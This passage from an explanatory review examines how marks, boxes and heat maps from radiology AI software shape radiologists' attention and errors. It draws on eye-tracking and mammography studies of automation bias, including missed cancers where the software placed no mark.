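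Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured the radiologists, while high scores prompted a second look. The marks alone therefore can't explain the improvement in AUROC. The radiologists also seem to have ignored some of the program's useful output. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out that the program did better alone than the radiologists did with its help.

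Boxes had a different effect on readers of chest radiographs. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tested three radiologists on 180 images from VinDr-CXR, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The correct boxes were ones that radiologists had drawn for the collection, and a radiologist had placed the wrong ones on structures that people often mistake for nodules, such as overlapping ribs. The researchers told the three readers that the boxes came from a program.

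On the 96 images with a correct box, the radiologists first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes. But they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this pattern as finding the nodule quickly and verifying thoroughly.

The radiologists may have taken longer with the boxes because they had less practice with the task. All three read with the boxes in the first session and without them at least two weeks later. Practice can't explain why they found the nodules sooner in the first session, so that effect more likely comes from the boxes.

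Marked regions do not reliably make readers faster. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, physicians were faster with a box than with a second radiograph, but neither eye-tracking study found that readers were faster with marks than without them.

A written cue may encourage more checking than a mark does. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors to judge whether radiographs showed a pleural effusion. Half could open a card with no heat map that named a region and described what to look for there, such as a blunted angle between the diaphragm and the ribs. When the program's advice was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the radiograph more often and looked at the radiograph for longer.

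The card described a sign that the reader could check for, whereas a mark shows only a location. But Han and colleagues did not test a version with marks, and looking more does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

### Where no mark appears

If marks draw attention to one part of an image, readers may neglect the rest. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias in action* (2026) with ten readers (median experience 14 years) from Britain's breast screening programme. The readers read 60 mammograms without help and again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the marks as polygons with a score.

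The researchers deliberately included many errors. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 examinations without cancer.

| Type of error | Measure | Unaided | With the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | Median share that readers found | 71% | 39% |
| Wrongly marked examinations | Median share that readers cleared | 21% | 39% |

A typical reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers without the software but only 5 or 6 with it. This is a large drop for experienced readers, who could evidently see most of these cancers unaided.

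Surprisingly, the readers did better with the software on the examinations that it had wrongly marked. A low score on a mark is weak evidence for cancer, so it may have reassured them. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without help, but only two did so with the software.

If the readers had become less willing to call women back in the second round, they would also have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, regardless of the marks. The readers always used the software in the second round, so the order could have contributed, though a second reading alone seems unlikely to halve the number of cancers that experts find.

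The eye-tracking results are harder to interpret. When the software had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without help (p = 0.03). Over 25 seconds, that is about 11 fixations instead of 12. The rate covers the whole examination, so it does not show how long anyone looked at the cancer. Taib and colleagues, in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". That may be part of the cause, but one fewer fixation can hardly explain the whole loss in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

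Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for examinations with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, although examinations with many marks may have been harder to read to begin with.

Readers can differ greatly in how much they depend on marks. Matsumoto and colleagues' study included 12 radiographs with a nodule but no box, and 12 normal ones with a wrong box. The table shows how many of each the radiologists read correctly.

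| | Nodule without a box: boxes off → on | Healthy lungs with a wrong box: boxes off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 7 → 8 | 12 → 11 |
| Radiologist 2 | 8 → 2 | 7 → 2 |
| Radiologist 3 | 5 → 7 | 12 → 10 |

Radiologist 2's answers matched the boxes on 95% of all images. With boxes, this reader had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82%, almost exactly the 80% for each that the researchers had built into the boxes. Without boxes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Following the boxes therefore improved this reader's overall results, though it made them much worse on images where the boxes were wrong. The other two radiologists found slightly more of the unmarked nodules with the boxes turned on, so a missing mark doesn't mislead every reader.

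Such misses may be more likely in ordinary screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that fewer than 1% of screening mammograms typically show cancer, and that people miss a large proportion of rare targets. They also struggle to search an image completely, partly because they don't clearly remember where they have already looked (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024, *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*). A reader who has just checked a marked region may therefore stop too early.

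Showing the marks later may help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* cites an experiment by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after they had searched the image. This supports the radiologists who want to form their own impression before switching on a heat map.

### From product marks to class activation maps

A class activation map is large and brightly coloured, so it should draw the reader's eye at least as strongly as a box. But the highlighted patch can be more than 10 cm wide, so the reader still has to find the nodule inside it. The map would probably save less time in reaching the finding than the 1.3 seconds Matsumoto and colleagues measured with boxes drawn tightly around nodules.

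The higher agreement with correct advice is also a best case, because its boxes and arrows marked the place a radiologist considered important. Grad-CAM maps often peak outside the radiologists' outline. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, which used real Grad-CAM maps, a map alone helped only slightly even in the favourable cases.

When the advice is wrong, an expert's box most resembles a map that highlights a plausible part of the lung. It is much less like a map that highlights the collarbones, as one did in Jabbour and colleagues' trial. Prinster and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether odd-looking maps help readers reject errors, a possibility suggested by Pesapane and colleagues' study.

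Readers' ability to dismiss weak marks may not carry over to class activation maps either. Transpara and Lunit score each marked region, so a reader can see when a mark deserves little weight. Rescaling a class activation map hides the strength of the evidence, so the reader can't tell that a mark is weak unless the program also prints the probability.

Colour maps can influence readers much as other marks do. In a study of lung nodules that RSNA describes, a program coloured chest radiographs from blue to red, and readers were more likely to follow the program when its diagnostic performance was high. The colours showed the probability of a nodule at each location, which a class activation map does not show.

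The effect of missing marks probably carries over best to programs that draw a map only for flagged findings. When such a program misses a nodule, the reader sees a radiograph without colour, much like the unmarked images in these studies. If a program draws a map for every finding, flagged or not, every image has colour, but the red patch may draw the reader's attention away from the nodule. Matsumoto and colleagues' study included 12 similar radiographs, on which a box marked another place but not the nodule. Radiologist 2 did much worse on these when the boxes were shown, but the other two radiologists did no worse.
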